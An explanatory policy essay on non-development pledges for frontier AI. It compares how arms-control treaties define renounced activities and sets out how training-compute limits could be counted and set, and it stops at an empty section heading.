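# What a State Gives Up When It Pledges Not to Develop Frontier AI

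## What a state promises when it gives up frontier AI development

A non-development pledge is a state's binding promise not to develop frontier AI or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build such models today. The idea of a pledge comes from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most states renounced nuclear weapons but kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Some writers on AI governance want a comparable regime for AI. They fear that future models could help people make biological or cyber weapons, or could escape human control, and that one state without rules could undermine the precautions of all the others.

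"Development" is a vague word. It plainly covers a company that spends months and billions of dollars training a new model, but it could also cover a university group that downloads somebody else's model and adjusts it over a weekend. Until the text of a pledge draws a line between the two, it is unclear what the state has given up. Drafters can draw that line by the amount of computing that goes into a model, by what the model can do, by forbidding certain ways of reworking or copying other people's frontier models, or by forbidding a state to hold such models at all.

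### Making and spreading a frontier model

A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this process an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

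Pre-training is the first large training run, in which the model picks up general patterns from a huge dataset. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning, which is further training on new data or tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions or works through a long programming job. Pre-training once took nearly all the compute, but developers now use a growing share for post-training, so a pledge that counts only pre-training would miss that share.

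When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further. Running the model to get outputs is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights, even when a user finds a cleverer way to phrase a question.

Most commercial developers keep a model's weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can monitor those requests, set conditions, and cut off a customer or a whole country. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no one can recall the weights once they are published. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people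 from using the open-weight models already in circulation, but feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily.

A developer can also reproduce much of a model's capability without having its weights. In distillation, the developer collects the outputs of a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on them. The student rarely matches the teacher at everything, but it can gain a good part of the teacher's skill for much less than the teacher cost, and ordinary API access may be enough. A state could therefore obtain something close to a frontier model by downloading, distilling, buying or stealing, without the giant training run that people associate with the word "development".

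### What states would get in return

Few states would make such a promise without getting something in return. The usual offer is access to advanced chips, access to other countries' models, or membership in the body that makes the rules. The offer is somewhat persuasive because so few firms and countries supply the chips.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, envisages a club centred on the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, share its benefits, and cooperate to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. States that would otherwise gain little from frontier AI might receive subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity for inference, training for local experts, or cash. A member that broke the rules could be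 expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that states apply them. Only states that pass could import the newest AI chips. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would remain effective because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years, sometimes within months. Belfield also concedes that the agreement invites an old complaint against the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. The paper names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as chip importers that could resent this division.

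Neither plan contains a non-development pledge, though both borrow the nuclear regime's vocabulary and its rule that suppliers export only to states under inspection. A member of O'Keefe's club may train a frontier model if the model meets the safety standard, and so may a state with Belfield's certificate.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. MIRI's researchers expect that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Every party, including the United States and China, would promise not to develop it and not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. In return, only parties could own or run the chips and chip factories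 that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. People could keep using today's AI, but Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo useful capabilities and that the United States would lose its lead.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft goes through all fifteen articles. The draft begins with the promise and the definitions, then sets up two governing bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus, and a technical body does the daily work. The next articles limit training runs, gather large clusters of chips into monitored facilities, track chip production and check what the chips are doing. Others restrict research that would make powerful AI cheaper to build or harder to detect. The rest cover inspections, whistleblowers, disputes, sanctions, narrow military action as a last resort, tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal.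 A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and the other parties may use that year to make sure it does not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

The chip half of the bargain has a loose precedent in US policy. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US export rule due to take effect in May 2025 sorted countries into three groups for the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargo, and a large middle group. But a country's group depended on its relations with Washington, and no country could move to a better one by renouncing anything. The Trump administration signalled before the rule was due to take effect that it would repeal it.

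Uppsala University (2026) warns that if mid-sized economies rely on foreign frontier AI, suppliers may restrict the service, hold back the best capabilities or take data, and the buyers have no say in which values the systems embody. One alternative is to build frontier AI together. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that Europe and other middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing capacity, though keeping up afterwards would take much more money. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A middle power that signs the pledge would give up an option for joint development that it may still have.

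Each side also has reason to fear that the other will renege. The supplier can switch off API access, which makes it safe to offer but a poor return for a permanent promise. Chips and model weights on a state's own soil are worth more to that state, but O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep them.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no state that has pledged not to develop frontier AI. Governments produced many texts on frontier AI that autumn, but they were far from such a pledge.

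In September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but they don't pledge to give anything up. On 9 November nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl published (2026). They undertake to evaluate models in a common framework, take responsibility for harm and share information about incidents. In the first sentence they affirm a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", which is roughly the opposite of giving it up. The French safety group CeSIA found the declaration too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

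The United States and China, the two leading powers, have agreed on less. After a summit in September, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also said that Iran should honour its non-development pledge, which covers nuclear weapons. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions by AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That agreement limits how the two countries use AI but leaves them free to develop any AI they like.

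### The parts of a pledge clause

There is no signed pledge to examine, so this section uses the draft by Scher and colleagues as its example. The draft's central clause forbids a party to conduct training runs above certain limits, or to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. A clause of this kind has five parts, and a drafter can get any one of them wrong even if the others are right.

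Proposals differ on what a state would give up. O'Keefe defines frontier AI as the general-purpose systems at the forefront of capabilities, while Belfield defines it as the models with the largest training compute yet. A model that reached the forefront through clever distillation on a small compute budget would meet only O'Keefe's definition, and a model from a huge but badly run training effort would meet only Belfield's. Both definitions are relative, so what they cover changes over time. A state that gave up frontier models could, a few years later, lawfully build a copy of a model that caused concern when it signed. Scher and colleagues instead use a fixed definition, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because testing for that directly would be dangerous, they add a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits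 is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intent.

What a state gives up also depends on the verbs in its pledge. Suppose a health ministry downloads an open-weight frontier model, runs it on its own servers, and later fine-tunes it on hospital records. If the state promised only not to *develop* frontier models, the ministry may download and run the model, but whether it may fine-tune it is open to dispute. If the state promised not to *acquire* or *possess* them, the ministry is in breach as soon as the download finishes. A promise not to *use* them would rule out even querying the same model through a foreign company's API. A promise only not to *transfer* them would allow all of this, provided the ministry gives no copy to anyone else. Scher and colleagues also include "seek to develop", which covers a project before any model exists.

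The threshold is the level at which the prohibition begins. It can be an amount of compute, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, or a limit on what the model can do, called a capability threshold.

Deciding whom the pledge binds is harder than the word "state" suggests. A company based in the pledging state may rent chips in another country, and a clause limited to the state's territory would not cover what it does there. Belfield, writing about domestic rules, covers both training within a country and training by firms headquartered there. Binding the state's own agencies is a separate problem. O'Keefe expects governments to find it harder to restrain their own AI projects than to regulate private firms, and one would most expect a breach in a military laboratory.

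Finally, Scher and colleagues allow exceptions. Their technical body can authorise safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director judges safe, in some cases even above the prohibited level, but the Executive Council can veto these exceptions. Who grants them matters most, because if each state could decide for itself what counts as medical, it could exempt much of the work it had pledged to give up.

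### A limit for some states or for all

Most published limits on training come from proposals to cap every country, including the leaders. Scher and colleagues chose theirs by asking how much training is safe for anyone to do, given that nobody knows how much is dangerous. States outside the frontier need to ask how much training would make them competitors at the frontier, so they need not adopt the global limit.

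States that make this pledge could set a lower limit on training compute. Few of them train very large models, and if the bargain works, they can get better models from abroad than they would have built. They would therefore give up less under a low limit than the United States or China would. But Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly increase what a developer can get from the same compute, so a state could stay under a fixed limit and still build a more capable model every year.

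The limit could instead be set relative to the leaders, for example at a hundredth of the training compute of their largest known run. That would keep the pledging state at a steady distance behind them. But the limit would rise as the leaders advance, until the state could lawfully train a model that would have alarmed everybody at the signing. Such a limit would also be awkward to put in a treaty because it depends on a rival's trade secret. Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates of training compute exist only for some models because developers publish so little.

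### Judging a definition

A definition of frontier AI development is worth signing only if it is verifiable, meaning that other parties could detect a significant breach in time to respond, even if the state tries to hide it. The standard is limited to significant breaches because a laboratory that exceeds a limit by a few per cent threatens no one. It includes hidden breaches because inspectors who find only what a state declares offer no protection. Timing matters especially with AI, because a state that finishes training before anyone notices already has the weights and can copy them.

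The other test is whether the pledge has loopholes, which are ways to gain what it was meant to deny while complying with its wording. If the text forbids only large pre-training runs, a state can take an open-weight model and put its effort into post-training. Scher and colleagues worry about a more distant case, in which a ban that covers only machine learning pushes researchers towards a new kind of AI outside the definition.

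A broad definition, though the obvious remedy, also restricts harmless work, such as a hospital's diagnostic model or a university group's weekend project. That burden counts against a definition even when it passes both tests, because a state that finds the pledge stifling will refuse to sign or look for a way out. Scher and colleagues ran into this problem with their first definition. They wanted "artificial intelligence" to cover whatever researchers might invent next, and they concede that the result is possibly too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers.

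## How arms-control treaties define a renounced activity

Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties had to deal with much the same problem. A weapons programme uses many of the same materials, machines and experts as ordinary industry, so a ban has to separate the two. Treaties have done this by naming a forbidden end product, forbidding a purpose, setting a numerical limit, and having a state give up an earlier technology that the weapon depends on.

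### A forbidden product: the bomb

Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) commits states without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them "or other nuclear explosive devices". The second phrase means a state can't build a bomb and claim it is for peaceful uses such as excavation. (India, which never joined the treaty, described its 1974 test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".) But the treaty doesn't define "manufacture". It also doesn't define a nuclear weapon, as Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, or specify what evidence would show that a state is trying to get one.

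During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, other governments asked the United States what it thought the word "manufacture" covered. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, reprints his statement in full. The United States thought a comprehensive definition was impossible because nobody could foresee every case. Foster said that facts showing that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that could only be relevant to an explosive. Enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material would not in themselves be violations if they were part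 of a peaceful programme under international inspection.

Foster's test allows any state with a believable civilian reason to produce fissile material, which is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) describe "threshold" states, which could build at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They think a state can aim for this position without clearly violating the NPT. They quote a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who in 2024 compared his country's capabilities to the parts of a car, saying Iran had made the engine and the gearbox but each served its own purpose.

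Foster's test also makes a breach hard to establish. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran was violating Article II, citing its secrecy, its hidden purchasing networks and the lack of a reasonable economic case for its nuclear programme. It relied on Foster and argued that judging compliance requires weighing all the facts together, including the state's purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts reject this reading, and that the NPT has no mechanism for ruling on violations. US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but the State Department didn't treat the matter as resolved until 2016.

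A product ban at least has a clear endpoint in the nuclear case, because a bomb is a different kind of thing from a reactor. Frontier models and weaker models are both files of weights, and no agreed point separates the two. AI also has few of Foster's single-use components, since the same chips, data and training software serve small models and large ones. The threshold problem also applies to AI, because a state could test its methods on small, permitted models, assemble the staff and the chips, and be a few months of computing away from a frontier model without having broken its pledge.

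The treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Such a ban would cover the preparatory work that Article II leaves open. But states would then argue over the meaning of "materially" instead of "manufacture", so a drafter would still have to list the banned activities.

A separate dispute concerns the word "control" in the NPT, which bars nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries and says it keeps control of them. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) calls the legality of this practice an intractable problem. A pledging state could face a similar dispute if a foreign company ran a frontier model in a data centre on its soil, so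 the pledge ought to settle whether hosting a model counts as acquiring it.

### A forbidden purpose: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals by purpose, because many chemicals that can kill people are also ordinary industrial goods. Under its "general purpose criterion", toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes and holds them in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. The four kinds of permitted purpose are peaceful ones (such as industry and medicine), protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

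The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* emphasises that prohibition is the default. A state's activity has to fit within an exception to be allowed. The quantity rule helps inspectors because they can examine how much of a chemical is held instead of trying to judge intentions. For example, a laboratory would have trouble justifying several tonnes of a nerve agent as medical research.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that identify what states must declare and inspectors must check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* explicitly says that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, though people often mistake them for the ban itself. Chlorine is on none of these lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. The world uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and The Trench argues that no inspection system could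 cope with such volumes.

In 2018, attackers in Britain tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists but was already covered by its general criterion. Member states added novichoks to the strictest schedule in 2019, the first change to the convention's chemicals annex. Russia objected at first but, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, agreed after the others accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that such changes bind every party 180 days after formal notice, without new ratification.

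The exception for law enforcement has caused more trouble, because some governments worried that others would use it as cover for developing sprays that act on the central nervous system. In 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) underlines that the convention's prohibitions extend beyond the listed chemicals. TASS reported that Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and said that about 10,000 of them had uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and other areas.

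Purpose is a poor basis for the central promise in an AI pledge. A frontier model that a state trains to design medicines can also do many other things, and the state can redirect it with a few typed instructions. The model may also develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that unavoidably makes a dangerous chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of its output and inspectors can visit. A similar limit would be hard to apply to a model, because it's unclear what 3 per cent of its abilities would mean.

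Purpose could work better for defining the exceptions. If a health ministry says it is training a model to read X-rays, a "types and quantities" rule would require it to show that its data and computing fit that task. Pairing a broad ban with a shorter list for inspection would also suit AI, because inspectors can't watch every university computer. A pledge could also borrow the quick amendment procedure, though the chemical annex went 22 years without an amendment, and a gap that long would be far too long for AI.

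These definitions do not ensure compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, bans by purpose, type and quantity, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under the convention until defectors exposed the programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to request a short-notice inspection of another, which the suspected state cannot refuse.

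### Numbers, from nuclear tests to uranium

A numerical limit looks more objective than a definition based on purpose, provided compliance can be measured. Verification also shaped the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Seismologists could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes at a distance, and Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept. The three countries moved their testing underground and continued designing new warheads for decades. States negotiating an AI pledge will likewise be tempted to exempt activities that are hard to detect, and AI development would then probably shift to those activities.

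The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Either superpower could have evaded the limit by calling a weapons test a peaceful explosion, so the two negotiated a second treaty that applied the same limit to individual underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* contains the hearings in which the Senate considered both treaties together.

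The dispute that followed was about how to measure explosions. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, but the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same force. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the government had made a mistake in converting seismic readings to explosive force. In 1988 each side brought instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. A new protocol then provided for on-site measurement, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A limit on AI training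 could sensibly include a similar allowance.

A limit of zero doesn't end such arguments. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reproduces the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 and lists it as still not in force. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define an explosion, so the dispute has shifted to very small ones. In 2019 the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero limit.

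The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers limited both how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Iran could enrich only to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level suited to power reactors (weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent). It could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Limiting both makes sense because either a large stock of weakly enriched uranium or a small stock of highly enriched uranium gives a state a head start on a bomb.

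These numbers made it fairly easy to establish whether Iran was complying. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that Iran twice corrected slight breaches of a separate 130-tonne limit on heavy water by shipping the surplus abroad. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. From July 2019, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran was exceeding one limit after another, and it eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The dispute was over whether Iran had an excuse. Iran cited a paragraph that let it stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned, but France, Germany and Britain denied that this gave it any right to do so. Verifying compliance with a numerical limit still requires access, and from February 2021 the IAEA could no longer verify the size of Iran's total stock of enriched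 uranium.

The analogy with AI is weakest in measurement. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample but cannot tell from a file of weights how much computing went into training the model. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test, but not a training run. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, still needs as much further enrichment for use in a bomb as it did then, whereas a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve.

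### Iran's list of forbidden design work

The Iran deal also filled some of the gap in Article II for one country. Section T of its first annex listed work that could help to design a bomb. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers, or to develop or use certain neutron sources set off by explosives. It also gave up detonation systems and high-speed cameras suitable for bomb development, unless the deal's joint commission approved them for other uses. Another part of the deal barred research on plutonium and uranium metallurgy for fifteen years. Foster had said the NPT clearly permitted research on metallic plutonium for power reactors, so Iran accepted more than the treaty required.

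But Section T didn't specify how to verify compliance. Unlike other parts of the deal, it neither required declarations nor gave inspectors access to particular sites. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that his agency's tools for Section T were limited and asked the parties to clarify it. The United States insisted that the agency should verify compliance, while Russia held that it had no mandate to do so. The IAEA later reported that it had continued to monitor these restrictions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agency had been unable to do so since February 2021.

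Section T of the Iran nuclear deal, which bars Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, is perhaps the closest precedent for AI. Enrichment requires halls of centrifuges, but a simulation requires only a computer and skilled people, as does much of AI development. A list modelled on Section T could name distillation or particular training methods, so that the parties would not have to argue about what "development" means. They would also need to agree on a verification procedure to avoid repeating the dispute over how to verify Section T.

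### Giving up the precursor

In a 2009 agreement with the United States on civilian nuclear cooperation, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, so the promise ruled out both ways of producing bomb material there. In return, the UAE could buy American nuclear technology and fuel. It has since built four power reactors that run on imported fuel.

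Under such a rule, an enrichment plant is a breach whatever its owner says it is for, so nobody needs to investigate motives. A 2026 commentary on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, argues that the NPT needs to clarify which "peaceful" activities it permits, citing fuel-making in Iran, North Korea and Iraq. But many governments take the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT to include making their own fuel. American officials called the UAE agreement a "gold standard", but Saudi Arabia spent years resisting the same terms. The UAE had foreseen such resistance, and its agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal.

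A similar bargain is on offer in AI, with API access in place of imported fuel. Model weights are less like fuel, because running a model doesn't use them up the way a reactor uses up its fuel.

AI has no obvious equivalent of an enrichment plant. The UAE could give up enrichment and still generate nuclear power because reactors and centrifuges are different machines. The chips that train a frontier model can also run one, so a state that gave up large clusters of them would lose much of its ability to run AI at home. The UAE also had no enrichment plant to close in 2009, but it now has laboratories that train their own language models, so a pledge not to develop frontier AI would require it to give up more. Its nuclear promise applies to its own territory, which works well enough for enrichment because hardly anyone abroad would rent it a plant, but the same limit would not work for chips,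 which it could rent abroad.

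## Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute is the closest AI equivalent to the Iran deal's limit on uranium enrichment, and several draft treaties contain one. Such a limit consists of a maximum amount of compute and a rule for what counts towards it. Most of the argument is about the maximum, but a lenient counting rule can make even a low maximum ineffective.

### Working out the count

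A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips multiply every parameter (the engineers' word for a weight) by another number and add up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. This gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

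The formula counts only "active" parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer eighteen times too high. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* use the total number of parameters, but only for "dense" models, which use all of them for every token. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, identifies a need for standard methods, partly because compute is hard to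 estimate for complex designs.

The Commission also accepts a count based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips reached half that speed, the Commission arrives at about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At the same rate, a thousand H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over three weeks.

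Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A model six times as large took little more than half as much compute. With a budget of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer could train a dense model of 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens, or one of 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion. The smaller model would need much less compute to run, which might suit a state with few chips.

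### What the counting rule has to settle

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but allow more operations per second. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and would ban AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> of them. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, so on a literal reading its training contained hardly any FLOP. Even if four 8-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, V3's total would be roughly 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, still below the cap. Scher and colleagues avoid this undercounting by using either the number of operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also covers integer operations, which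 is sensible because chips can do AI arithmetic with whole numbers too.

The rule must also specify whether developers add up the compute used in different stages of training. Under the EU's AI Act, they count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces) toward one total. Scher and colleagues set their limits per training run, with a separate limit for post-training. A developer might therefore try to split a large run into smaller ones, each starting from the weights produced by the last. In their draft, American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and could refuse such a series. A pledge without this approval requirement should count the compute already used to produce the starting weights toward each new run's total.

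The Commission already requires a developer who averages the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, to count the compute that went into them. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three models trained with 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each would be legal, but averaging them would produce a model over the limit, with a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Synthetic data is harder to handle. Generating a token takes only the forward step, at about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a developer uses a model of V3's size to generate ten trillion tokens and keeps the best one trillion. Generating them takes 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Commission counts all ten trillion, because the developer needed the bad samples to pick the good ones. But it leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public text. That exemption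 is reasonable in a law about documentation and safety testing, but under a ban, a developer could publish its synthetic data first and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a rule that is stricter in principle than the Commission's. It would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through AI-generated material until a person has made a significant change to it. It would also count the teacher model's compute in distillation, which the Commission leaves out. An auditor would struggle to apply this rule to a dataset that has passed through dozens of models.

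Aguirre's count of training compute leaves out trial models that people discard, and the Commission's leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. The Commission reasons that such work helps the final model only through what people learn from it. But a developer who trains twenty models and keeps the best has benefited from training the other nineteen, just as one who filters synthetic data benefits from generating the data it rejects. Scher and colleagues count large searches for the best training settings as training. Counting every failed experiment would burden ordinary research, so a pledge might exempt a failed run only if the developer has deleted its weights. Otherwise the developer could call a run a failure, keep the weights and resume training later.

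The Commission allows developers' estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30 per cent. A developer who reports 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup>. A treaty could require better records.

### The numbers on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a limit on training compute: the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button"; and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others. The table also includes Miotti's earlier treaty draft and two laws that use compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

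| Text | FLOP | What happens above the number | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on training | Approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Miotti, treaty draft | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on development, possession and use | Regulation from 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban on training | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban on training | Licence from 10<sup>25</sup> |
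| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban on training and use | Reporting from 10<sup>25</sup> |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Safety duties | Not comparable |
| California's frontier AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | Not comparable |

Neither law forbids training a large model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a company that does the required safety work may go as far above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as it likes. The EU chose that threshold for a much milder purpose than banning frontier development, though diplomats looking for a ready-made number may want to borrow it.

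Comparisons with the frontier are rough because developers publish so little. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the energy that computing uses, takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the size of a frontier training run. The largest runs may well exceed this round figure, but it is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. A run of that size is 300 times the limit of Scher and colleagues, 30 times that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and three times California's trigger.

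It is also less than a third of 10<sup>27</sup>. A state could therefore accept the limit in *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's essay and still train a model on the scale of the 2026 frontier. Aguirre's limit, which he set above any model that existed when he wrote, suits his aim of stopping everyone from building superintelligence. But a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> is of no use in a non-development pledge, because the state would give up nothing that anyone has yet built.

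A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP fits the purpose of the pledge much better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP as 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A state limited to 10<sup>25</sup> could therefore train at about half the scale of GPT-4. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the state could not repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run.

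### What the same number buys later

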